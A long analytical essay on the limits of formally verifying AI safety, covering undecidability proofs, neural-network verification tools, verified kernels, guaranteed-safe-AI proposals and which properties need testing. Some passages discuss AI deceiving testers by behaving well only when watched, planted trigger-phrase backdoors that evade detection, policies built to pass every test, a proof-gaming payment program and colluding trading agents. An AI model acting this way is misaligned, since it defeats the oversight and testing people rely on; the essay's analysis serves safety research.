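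Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs and dismissed them. They expect a superintelligence to use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and to take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need both to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. But using a Turing-complete language does not rule out a proof, since an engineer can write the payment program in one and still prove that it enforces the limit. The open-ended input is a more serious difficulty, because a proof about harm in the world needs a description of that world.

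One of their own illustrations has since become evidence for CSER's side. The busy beaver problem asks how many symbols a Turing machine with a given number of states can write before it stops. It is undecidable in general, and in 2016 it was unsolved even for five states, because there were about 40 machines that nobody had been able to prove run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof covering every five-state machine. It confirmed that the record holder from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, cannot be beaten.

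CSER's advice is harder to follow for agents that write and run their own code, as many now do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds that the safety of agents with tools is decidable only under constraints, such as a limit on the number of steps, and that lifting any one of them makes it undecidable again. CSER also concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, which it regards as a great potential source of risk.

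### Designing for a proof

Melo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as CSER, although their proof resembles that of Alfonseca and colleagues. They recommend building alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. If designers start with a finite set of components that provably have a property, and use only a finite set of operations that preserve it, everything they build in a finite number of steps also has the property. This produces an infinite set of provably aligned systems that a computer could list one by one.

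Halting is a simple example. Any finite stack of neural network layers always halts, because each layer performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Loops, such as the one in an agent's scaffold, remove this guarantee. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, which a counter can enforce. They also suggest giving the system a penalty for running that grows until it exceeds any possible reward, but this works only if the system acts on that penalty, which somebody would have to verify.

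Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, and that halting only makes alignment decidable. Even decidability also requires a maximum input length. Consider a program that receives a number *n*, simulates another program *M* for *n* steps, and outputs something harmful if *M* has stopped by then and something harmless if it has not. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever produces the harmful output means deciding whether *M* halts, because *n* can be as large as we like. The neural network in their worked example does have a maximum input length.

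Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that finiteness helps only with one fixed system. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds across finite configurations of every size. This is correct, but a firm runs its agent on hardware of a known size, so it seldom needs a guarantee for all sizes.

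### What the newer theorems assume

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a different kind of impossibility result. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes a single interaction (an input, an output and a policy) as a string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The paper assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed positive share of the strings of that length are compliant, which guarantees that compliant interactions of very high complexity exist.

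By the theorem, if a formal system proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then for all sufficiently large *n* the system cannot prove any statement of the form "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*". If it could, a program could search the proofs until it found such a statement and then print *x*. The program would need to contain only the listing procedure, whose length is fixed, and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. For large *n* the program would be shorter than *n* bits, so *K*(*x*) would be less than *n* and the system would have proved a false statement.

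Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity, but that does not follow. The theorem rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that high complexity alone is unprovable. Suppose the policy is to pay no more than $500, and the agent pays $20 after receiving a long email of random characters. A verifier only has to compare 20 with 500, however complex the email is. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but a program that checks those proofs is itself a fixed verifier of the kind the conclusion rules out.

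Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem is about systems that modify themselves, where a proof about one version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into a successor. The theorem assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, whether an update leaves a program's safety status unchanged is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

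Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next update, unless the system has stopped changing. The paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps only its answer to the input 0. We can therefore predict with certainty that every safe program will become unsafe at the next update. No algorithm can decide, however, whether an arbitrary program is safe to begin with.

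The paper also accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. The purchasing agent could rewrite its own instructions every night, and the spending limit would still hold as long as the agent could not alter the payment program or gain access to the account another way.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system acting as the verifier can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call the system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

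In the simplest version of the proof, *A* always finishes and does not use chance. A short program runs *A* on the program's own code to check whether the program always halts. If *A* returns "yes", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts at once. An accurate *A* can never return "yes", because doing so would make the answer false, so the program does halt. People who assume that *A* is accurate can follow this reasoning to prove that the program halts, but *A* cannot return that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other semantic properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

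The human proof depends on trust and does not hold if *A* is inaccurate. The definition of human-level reasoning is also extremely demanding, since a system that leaves a single problem unsolved fails to meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their first version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used the word "safe" for what they now call "accurate". The change helps because the theorem limits what a verifier can determine about certain self-referential programs and does not show that capable AI systems must be dangerous.

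### Undecidable and intractable

A problem is intractable if an algorithm can solve it but would take far too long. Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network whose input always has *L* bits. Someone could run the network on all 2^*L* possible inputs and apply the judge to every output, which makes alignment "decidable, though intractable".

How intractable it is depends on *L*. A small controller that reads 32 bits from its sensors has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer checking a million inputs per second could check in 72 minutes. With 64 bits, the same check would take about 585,000 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens each, and no conceivable computer could try them all. However, a proof can avoid exhaustive checking by using the structure of the code, as the proof about the payment program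 does to cover infinitely many sequences of requests in a few lines.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that no method can quickly verify the safety of every AI policy. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using AND, OR and NOT. It is a tautology if it is true for every combination of values. Yao takes a formula and constructs an AI policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others, so the policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology. Checking for tautologies is coNP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can verify every such policy in polynomial time.

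This part of the argument is sound, but Yao also claims that the result covers small tolerated error rates, such as the one in a billion that society might demand of a powerful AI. If a formula is not a tautology, at least one of its 2^*m* inputs is unsafe, so the proof works only for tolerances below 2^−*m*. One in a billion is below that threshold only when *m* is 29 or less, and a computer could check all of the roughly 537 million possible 29-bit inputs in nine minutes. For larger systems, the proof does not apply to this tolerance.

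Yao also defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI will seek out the rare situations where its safeguards fail. But a claim of perfect safety already covers every situation, and the worst case in the theorem is the policy that is hardest to verify. Nobody has shown that training tends to produce such policies, and designers may be able to choose architectures that are easier to check.

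Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which makes them intractable but still decidable. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent in an arbitrary environment will ever violate corrigibility, roughly an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a verifier that makes random choices can decide safety over a fixed number of steps in polynomial time.

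### Why running the system is no escape

Running a system instead of proving its properties is subject to the same limits. If there were a general rule for how long to watch a program before concluding that it will never stop, anyone could solve the halting problem by following it. A run can show that a system violates a safety property, but not, in general, that it never will. If the agent that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture lies to a seller after three years, that run refutes the claim that it never lies. While it is still searching, its honesty so far doesn't show whether it will ever lie.

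*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* describes how a time limit on a check can fail. A dangerous program can have a "slow copy" that wastes *s* steps before doing exactly what the original does, so a check that stops after *s* steps will miss the danger. Similarly, Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but fails catastrophically on another input. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to a system that changes as its testers add tests, so that it passes every test at every stage but always fails somewhere else. These proofs construct a system to defeat a known set of tests, and Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that one is likely to arise by accident. They show that a perfect test record cannot by itself establish that a system will never fail when time or inputs are unlimited.

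If a system is deterministic and its inputs and number of steps are limited, running every case amounts to a proof. For the 32-bit controller, such a test would take 72 minutes. The firm could impose similar limits on its purchasing agent by stopping each negotiation after 200 steps and cutting every email to 1,000 tokens. Given an exact definition of a lie, an algorithm could then decide whether the agent ever lies within those limits. But there are 10^5,000 possible opening emails, and a million honest negotiations would cover at most a million of them.

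## What can be proved about AI systems and where the proofs stop

A proof that applies to whole ranges of inputs at once can cover more inputs than anyone could test. For trained neural networks, researchers state one condition on the input and another on the output, then try to prove that every input meeting the first leads to an output meeting the second. These methods work well on small networks that take numbers as input but are much weaker for language models. Engineers can often prove more about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself.

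### Proving a property of a small network

A neural network repeatedly adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A tiny network with one input and two such units might compute

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 2, and someone wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

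The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through each operation. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same *x*. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 2 for the first unit and at most 1 for the second. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of such overestimates but describes this family of methods as useful in practice.

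Splitting the problem into cases and writing each unit's output in terms of *x* gives the exact range. If *x* is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is at least 1, both units pass their inputs through, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The true range of *y* is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds.

One split was enough here because *x* is never negative, so the first unit always passes its input through. In a larger network, each unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

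Modern tools therefore delay splitting by first enclosing each undecided unit between two straight lines. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2, and never below α*z* for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting *z* = *x* − 1 shows that *y* is at least *x*/2, and so never negative, and at most *x* − α(*x* − 1). This upper bound can be as high as 2 when α is 0 but is exactly 1 when α is 1, so a good choice of slope gives the true range without any splitting. The tools search for good slopes automatically and split a unit into cases only if the bounds don't settle the question, a strategy called branch and bound.

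No known method always avoids the explosion of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that each encode a Boolean formula. Each input represents one of the formula's variables and ranges from 0 to 1. An expression such as ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero forces the variable to be either true or false. Other units check the parts of the formula. The network can produce a certain output exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

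### What current tools can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verification tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of tasks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

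A success rate of 94% sounds high, but nearly a third of the tasks concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (mostly weights) each. These examples from the main track give an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions for given ranges of five sensor values |
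| Power grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | The proposed settings break the grid's constraints by no more than a tolerance |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels change slightly |

Even the largest of these networks has about 1,700 times fewer parameters than Qwen3-235B, and some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are small because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

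The sentence classifiers are the most similar of these to the purchasing agent, because they deal with text. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers paraphrased each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. A tool has to prove that the small network labels every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any paraphrase whose list falls outside the box.

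Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that labels 83.54% of a set of test images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, a tool could prove that the label is correct and stays correct under small colour shifts. For another 6.58%, the tool reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

These tools can give unreliable results. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run on hardware that rounds. The organisers therefore check every counterexample on one fixed software version, and acknowledge that borderline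 cases could come out differently elsewhere.

### Transformers and language models

Attention makes transformers harder to verify than simpler networks. For each position, the network gives every token a score. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights for an average by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A change in one score therefore changes every weight.

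Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of this problem exactly. Suppose a verifier knows only the range of each score *s*ⱼ, and needs the lowest possible value of the average

Σ *c*ⱼ*e*^(*s*ⱼ) / Σ *e*^(*s*ⱼ)

Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average in only one direction, so the average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range. The tokens with the smallest *c*ⱼ take their highest possible scores, and the rest take their lowest. With 49 tokens, the verifier can therefore sort them by *c*ⱼ and check 50 cut-off points instead of all 2⁴⁹ (about 563 trillion) combinations.

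They tested this on small transformers that classify handwritten digits. For a model that distinguishes 0s from 1s using 49 image patches, the share of correctly classified images whose label was provably stable rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits, 16 patches and a disturbance of the same size, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

A different approach uses mechanistic interpretability to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the network worked. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that researchers have so far written such proofs by hand.

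Text also makes it harder to say which inputs a proof should cover. A slightly darker photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. They avoided the problem by verifying only the classifier's last step, when the prompt has become a list of numbers *x*ᵢ and the score increases with Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*. They drew boxes around the lists produced by 10,000 known toxic texts. The lowest score in a box is easy to find, because each *x*ᵢ can be set separately to whichever end of its range makes *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ smaller.

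All three tested classifiers would classify some points in these boxes as harmless. However, nobody can turn such a point back into text, so there may be no prompt that produces it. The boxes also define toxicity poorly. For the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

For full-sized language models, the strongest recent results apply to one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats the possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and passes finished ones to an automatic judge. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the unacceptable ones 0.15. The remaining 0.30 is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable response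 must be between 0.55 and 0.85.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. They proved that Llama-3.3-70B had less than a 90% chance of giving an acceptable response on 279 of the prompts. For Qwen3-4B, they proved that the chance was at least 90% on 142 prompts. Each prompt took about two minutes.

Producing this proof largely means running the model, because every step in the tree requires the model's actual probabilities. The proof covers one exact prompt and responses of at most 32 tokens, and the number of branches grows quickly with response length. A purchasing agent writes much longer emails, and each seller's reply creates a new prompt. The result also depends on the judge, in this case a toxicity classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification,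 and no comparable judge exists for whether an agent misleads a seller.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by steering the model towards harmful responses. Every harmful branch they find raises the proven minimum chance of harm, even if the steering is unreliable. The method can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

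### The software around the model

As with the payment program, engineers can prove limits on an agent's permissions that hold whatever the language model does. For example, if a program runs only the tools on a fixed list, the agent cannot delete a file unless one of those tools can. Such proofs assume that the agent is isolated, so that it can act only through the program.

An operating system's kernel, the program that controls access to memory and devices, usually enforces isolation. seL4 is a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification, and they later proved that it can keep programs apart. The argument resembles the one about the running total. A program can pass on a permission it holds but cannot create a new one. So if the agent cannot read the payroll file, and no program with permission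 to read it can pass that permission on, no sequence of requests will give the agent access.

There is also practical evidence that such proofs are useful. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on systems including a manned helicopter.

The firm could run the model in one compartment and the payment program in another, and give the bank password only to the payment program. The kernel's proof would then support the assumption that the agent has no other route to the account. But these guarantees cover only what the agent can reach. The agent needs email to do its job, and it can still use email to lie to a seller or talk an employee into paying an invoice by hand.

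### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs from software to an AI system's effects on the world. The approach combines a world model that includes the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

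The world model has to allow for uncertainty of two kinds. Sometimes people can put a probability on an event, such as a late delivery. Sometimes they can't, and the model then has to include several possibilities without saying how likely each one is. A guarantee might therefore take the form

*P*_w(harm) ≤ ε for every *w* in *W*

where *W* is the set of worlds considered possible and ε is the highest acceptable risk. For the purchasing agent, *W* would have to describe every email a seller might send, and "harm" would need a definition that covers misleading a seller.

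Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should have to provide such guarantees, because society already holds other safety-critical systems to high standards. They doubt that testing is enough to protect against attackers, who may be better than the testers at finding inputs that get past the safeguards and cause dangerous behaviour. A deceptive AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof that covers every input would deal with both problems, provided its world model and specification were right.

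The largest attempt to put this into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. In its original 2024 plan, ARIA aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

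ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models, and Ammann, now the programme's director, reports that £18 million went to proof tools instead. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without its help. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for applications in the physical world and made cybersecurity its main focus.

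The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which red teams will attack. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* adds that applicants must state their threat models and assumptions clearly. So in the near term the programme is mostly trying to prove things about software that AI helps to write, which is much easier than proving things about how an AI behaves in the world.

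### Objections and replies

Some advocates of provable safety have made very broad claims, for example that DNA synthesis machines could refuse to make any sequence without a proof that it is safe. Critics reply that such a proof would require predicting what a virus built from the sequence would do in a human body, and nobody has a world model that can do this. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

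The critics also point out that guarantees about physical systems would already be worth a great deal of money, yet self-driving cars come with no proof that they will not crash. NASA's engineers used formal methods on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They checked every state the design could enter, but the check did not cover the physics of the descent or whether a transistor would fail on the way. On this view, engineers can calculate useful estimates for physical systems but cannot guarantee outcomes.

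Advocates answer, as Melo and colleagues do, that engineers can design systems with a proof in mind. They add that formal methods are rare mainly because proofs take so much work, and that AI can now do that work. As for the world model, they argue that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has precise models.

The argument from physics is the weakest of these. Knowing the laws that govern atoms does not provide a usable model of a virus in a body, let alone of an office supplier. Engineers build working models from approximations made for a particular purpose and checked against measurements. The difficulty appears even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in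 someone else's server would require a description of every server it might contact.

The advocates are more convincing when they pursue narrower goals, such as protecting cryptographic keys, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could also supply designs with proofs, and a simple, trusted program could check the proofs. This would make many attacks harder, though it would not stop a dangerous AI from acting outside the protected systems.

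### What AI-written proofs change

As predicted, AI has made proofs easier to produce. In 2026, AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures and wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI is also good at building verification tools. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors.

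Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a machine-checked proof, because the program that checks it can be small and simple, even though finding the proof may take enormous effort. The seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. If AI can do most of this kind of work, engineers can formally verify far more of the software that surrounds AI models.

But as Ammann observes, once proofs become easy to produce, the result depends mainly on the specification and the assumptions. Suppose the firm asks an AI for a payment program and a proof that the running total *s* never exceeds 500. The AI could write a program that pays every request and never updates *s*. The total would stay at zero, so the proof would be valid, but the payments would soon empty the account. The specification should have referred to the payments themselves. An engineer would notice this mistake at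 once, but a similar one would be much harder to spot in a specification several thousand lines long.

The assumptions can fail as well. A correct program might approve exactly 500 dollars in payments, and the bank might then add a foreign currency fee. The firm cares about how much money leaves its account, but the proof covers only the requests that the program sends. Extending the proof to the account would require an accurate description of how the bank handles each request.

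Neither problem arises in the same way for a famous conjecture in mathematics. Mathematicians agreed on what it means long before anyone proved it, and its truth does not depend on how banks or suppliers behave. AI's success in proving such conjectures is therefore weak evidence that it will soon prove that an agent does no harm. An AI can suggest a definition of "harm" or a model of the office supply market. A proof checker can verify what follows from them, but not whether the definition captures what people care about or whether the model matches the market.

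### Proofs about a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised the underlying problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished between an abstract machine, which exists only as a set of definitions, and the physical machine that is supposed to behave like it. On the abstract machine, an instruction to replace *s* with *s* + *a* always does so by definition. On a physical computer, the instruction sets off electrical events that normally leave the right number in memory, but this depends on the chip, and a faulty component can leave the wrong number there.

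Fetzer argued that a proof about a program is therefore a proof about the abstract machine. To conclude anything about the physical machine, an engineer must also assume that it behaves as the definitions say, and only observation can support that assumption. The article angered many computer scientists, some of whom objected that it attacked a claim serious researchers did not make, but this objection does not refute his argument. The developers of seL4, for instance, stated that their original proof assumed correct hardware and a correct compiler, the program that translates C code into machine instructions.

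The premise is very well supported for ordinary computers. Manufacturers test their chips extensively, and billions of them add numbers correctly. So the firm can reasonably treat the proof as settling how its payment program will behave, even though a hardware fault could in principle break the limit.

A proof about an agent's conduct also assumes that the world matches the proof's model of it, and the evidence for that assumption is usually much weaker. Suppose someone proved that a purchasing agent never misleads a seller, but modeled sellers as sending only price lists and delivery dates. The proof would not apply to a seller who claims that a rival has gone bankrupt and asks the agent to confirm it. No further proof could reveal this omission. The firm using the agent would have to compare the model with real sellers' emails, and repeat the comparison whenever sellers change how they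 do business.

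## Which safety properties need the system to be run

An engineer can prove that the purchasing agent stays within its spending limit, but has to run it to find out how it treats sellers. Three questions help to show whether someone could derive a given property from a system's code and design:

1. Can someone state the property exactly in terms of the system's own inputs, outputs and memory?
2. Does it follow from a simpler description of the system, or from an outer limit on what the system can do?
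3. Does it depend on people or surroundings for which nobody has an accurate formal model?

A property is derivable if the answers are yes, yes and no.

The need for an exact statement already rules out many everyday wishes. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates a requirement, a condition on the environment, from a specification, which a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. "The office never runs out of coffee" is a requirement. "The program orders coffee whenever the recorded stock falls below ten bags" is a specification, and it prevents a shortage only if the records are right and the sellers deliver.

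A simpler description can be a coarse-graining, like the one that reduces Rule 146 to Rule 128. An outer limit is a component that every relevant action has to pass through, such as the payment program.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives two conditions under which a proof about a system's records also guarantees safety in the world. The first, fidelity, is that the records remain a valid description of the world as it changes. The second, adequacy, is that any world that fits acceptable records is safe. A payment system has fidelity if the recorded total is never less than the amount actually spent. Adequacy then follows by arithmetic, because a recorded total of at most 500 dollars means that the agent has spent at most 500 dollars. Nobody knows which records would meet these conditions for the claim that the agent has misled no seller.

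### Eight properties

| Property | Exact statement about the system? | Simpler description or outer limit? | Depends on unmodelled people or surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Isolation from a network | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Robustness to small image changes | Yes | Mostly for small networks | No |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Partly | None known | Partly |
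| Honesty under pressure | Partly | None known | Partly |
| Help given to a novice | No | None known | Yes |
| Fault rate across real users | Partly | None known | Yes |
| Collusion among trading agents | Partly | For some channels | Yes |

A spending cap is derivable because the program keeps the running total in memory and checks every payment. Payments already under way still need care. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) describe a hotel payment whose confirmation never arrives. Pausing the agent does not recall the payment, which may still go through minutes later. They proved in Lean that a payment service can rule out such late payments, whatever the agent requests. The service has to record each payment before authorising it, stop accepting new ones, and wait until every outstanding payment has either gone through or become impossible.

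Isolation from a network can be proved without running the system, because the kernel limits what each program can reach, whatever that program computes. Such proofs now cover widely used hardware. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports a proof for 64-bit Arm processors that one program cannot learn another's information without authorisation. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs for the component that separates customers' virtual machines on some of Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon's proofs cover the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but they assume a correct compiler and correct hardware, according to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the seL4 proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can leak information by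 varying how long its operations take. An engineer can therefore prove that a program has no access to the network, but cannot rule out every other way for information to escape.

Robustness to small image changes can be stated exactly as a property of the network alone. Current tools cannot prove it for most changes to large networks' inputs, so in those cases engineers have to run the network and look for counterexamples. The same property can therefore be proved for one network but need runs for another. The statement is exact because it leaves out many other changes, such as fog or a sticker on a road sign.

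Refusal of dangerous requests is harder to define. People can ask for dangerous help in slang, in a foreign language, or through a series of questions that each look harmless. A student and a poisoner might ask the same chemistry question. A specification would have to define which requests are dangerous and which answers count as refusals. Even with an automatic judge for the answers, Wadhwa and colleagues could only prove bounds for one prompt at a time. Nobody has a simpler description of a language model that predicts when it will refuse, so developers have to send it requests and read the answers.

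Honesty under pressure can be partly defined. Andon Labs' rule, which compares an agent's statements with the text available to it, works well for invented prices but misses true statements that mislead. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of provable safety, gives the example of a genuine photograph presented out of context. Whether the photograph misleads depends on what the viewer already believes. The pressure also comes from outside the system, such as a seller threatening to cancel an order or a manager demanding a lower price, so testers have to create it and see what the agent does.

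How much an AI model helps a novice with a dangerous task depends largely on the novice. Someone who understood the model perfectly could predict its answer to any question, but not which questions a novice would ask, which answers the novice would misunderstand, or whether the attempt would work. For biological dangers, predicting whether the attempt would work would require a formal model of biology, which *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes as wildly beyond current science. Researchers can instead compare how people perform with and without the AI model on a harmless task that needs similar skills.

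A model's fault rate across real users is an average over all the requests they make, weighted by how often they make each one. Even if a firm could instantly and exactly compute the model's answer to any request, it would still need those frequencies to calculate the rate. It can learn them only by watching real use, and they change as customers come and go.

Collusion among trading agents involves several systems at once. An engineer can prove that the agents cannot send one another messages, but each could still watch the others' prices and raise its own when theirs rise. Ciliberto and colleagues discuss a trading agent under a contract that limits how much money it commits and keeps its portfolio private. Their framework covers one agent under one contract, so it does not address collusion among several. High prices can also have innocent causes, such as rising costs. To detect collusion,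 testers have to run the agents together and vary the conditions.

### Beyond both methods

Developers can prove the spending cap, network isolation and the robustness of small image classifiers without running the system. They can support claims about the other five properties, and about the robustness of large classifiers, only by running it. For some properties, neither method works.

Suppose the company supplying the purchasing agent's model has secretly trained it to recommend one seller whenever an email contains a certain ten-token phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. The firm's testers do not know the phrase, and with 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts they will not find it by chance. A million normal negotiations would look the same whether or not the model had such a trigger. The trigger could also be an event that testers cannot stage, such as a real news story published two years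 after the tests.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no feasible amount of testing can detect some planted behaviours, and that for certain training methods even full access to the weights and training data does not help. Proof methods cannot get around the second, stronger result, because an efficient way to prove that ordinary models of that type contain no planted behaviour could also be used to tell clean models from those with planted behaviour.

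The class a property falls into also depends on how strong the claim is. Running the agent can support the claim that it rarely lies, but neither runs nor proofs can currently establish that it never lies, whatever anyone writes to it.

### Why these properties need runs

Engineers may have to run a system because no shortcut exists, as with an irreducible process, or because nobody has found one. They may also have to run it because the property depends on the world outside the system, in which case analysing the system alone could not settle whether the property holds. Young draws a related distinction between computational, informational and physical barriers to specifying safe behaviour.

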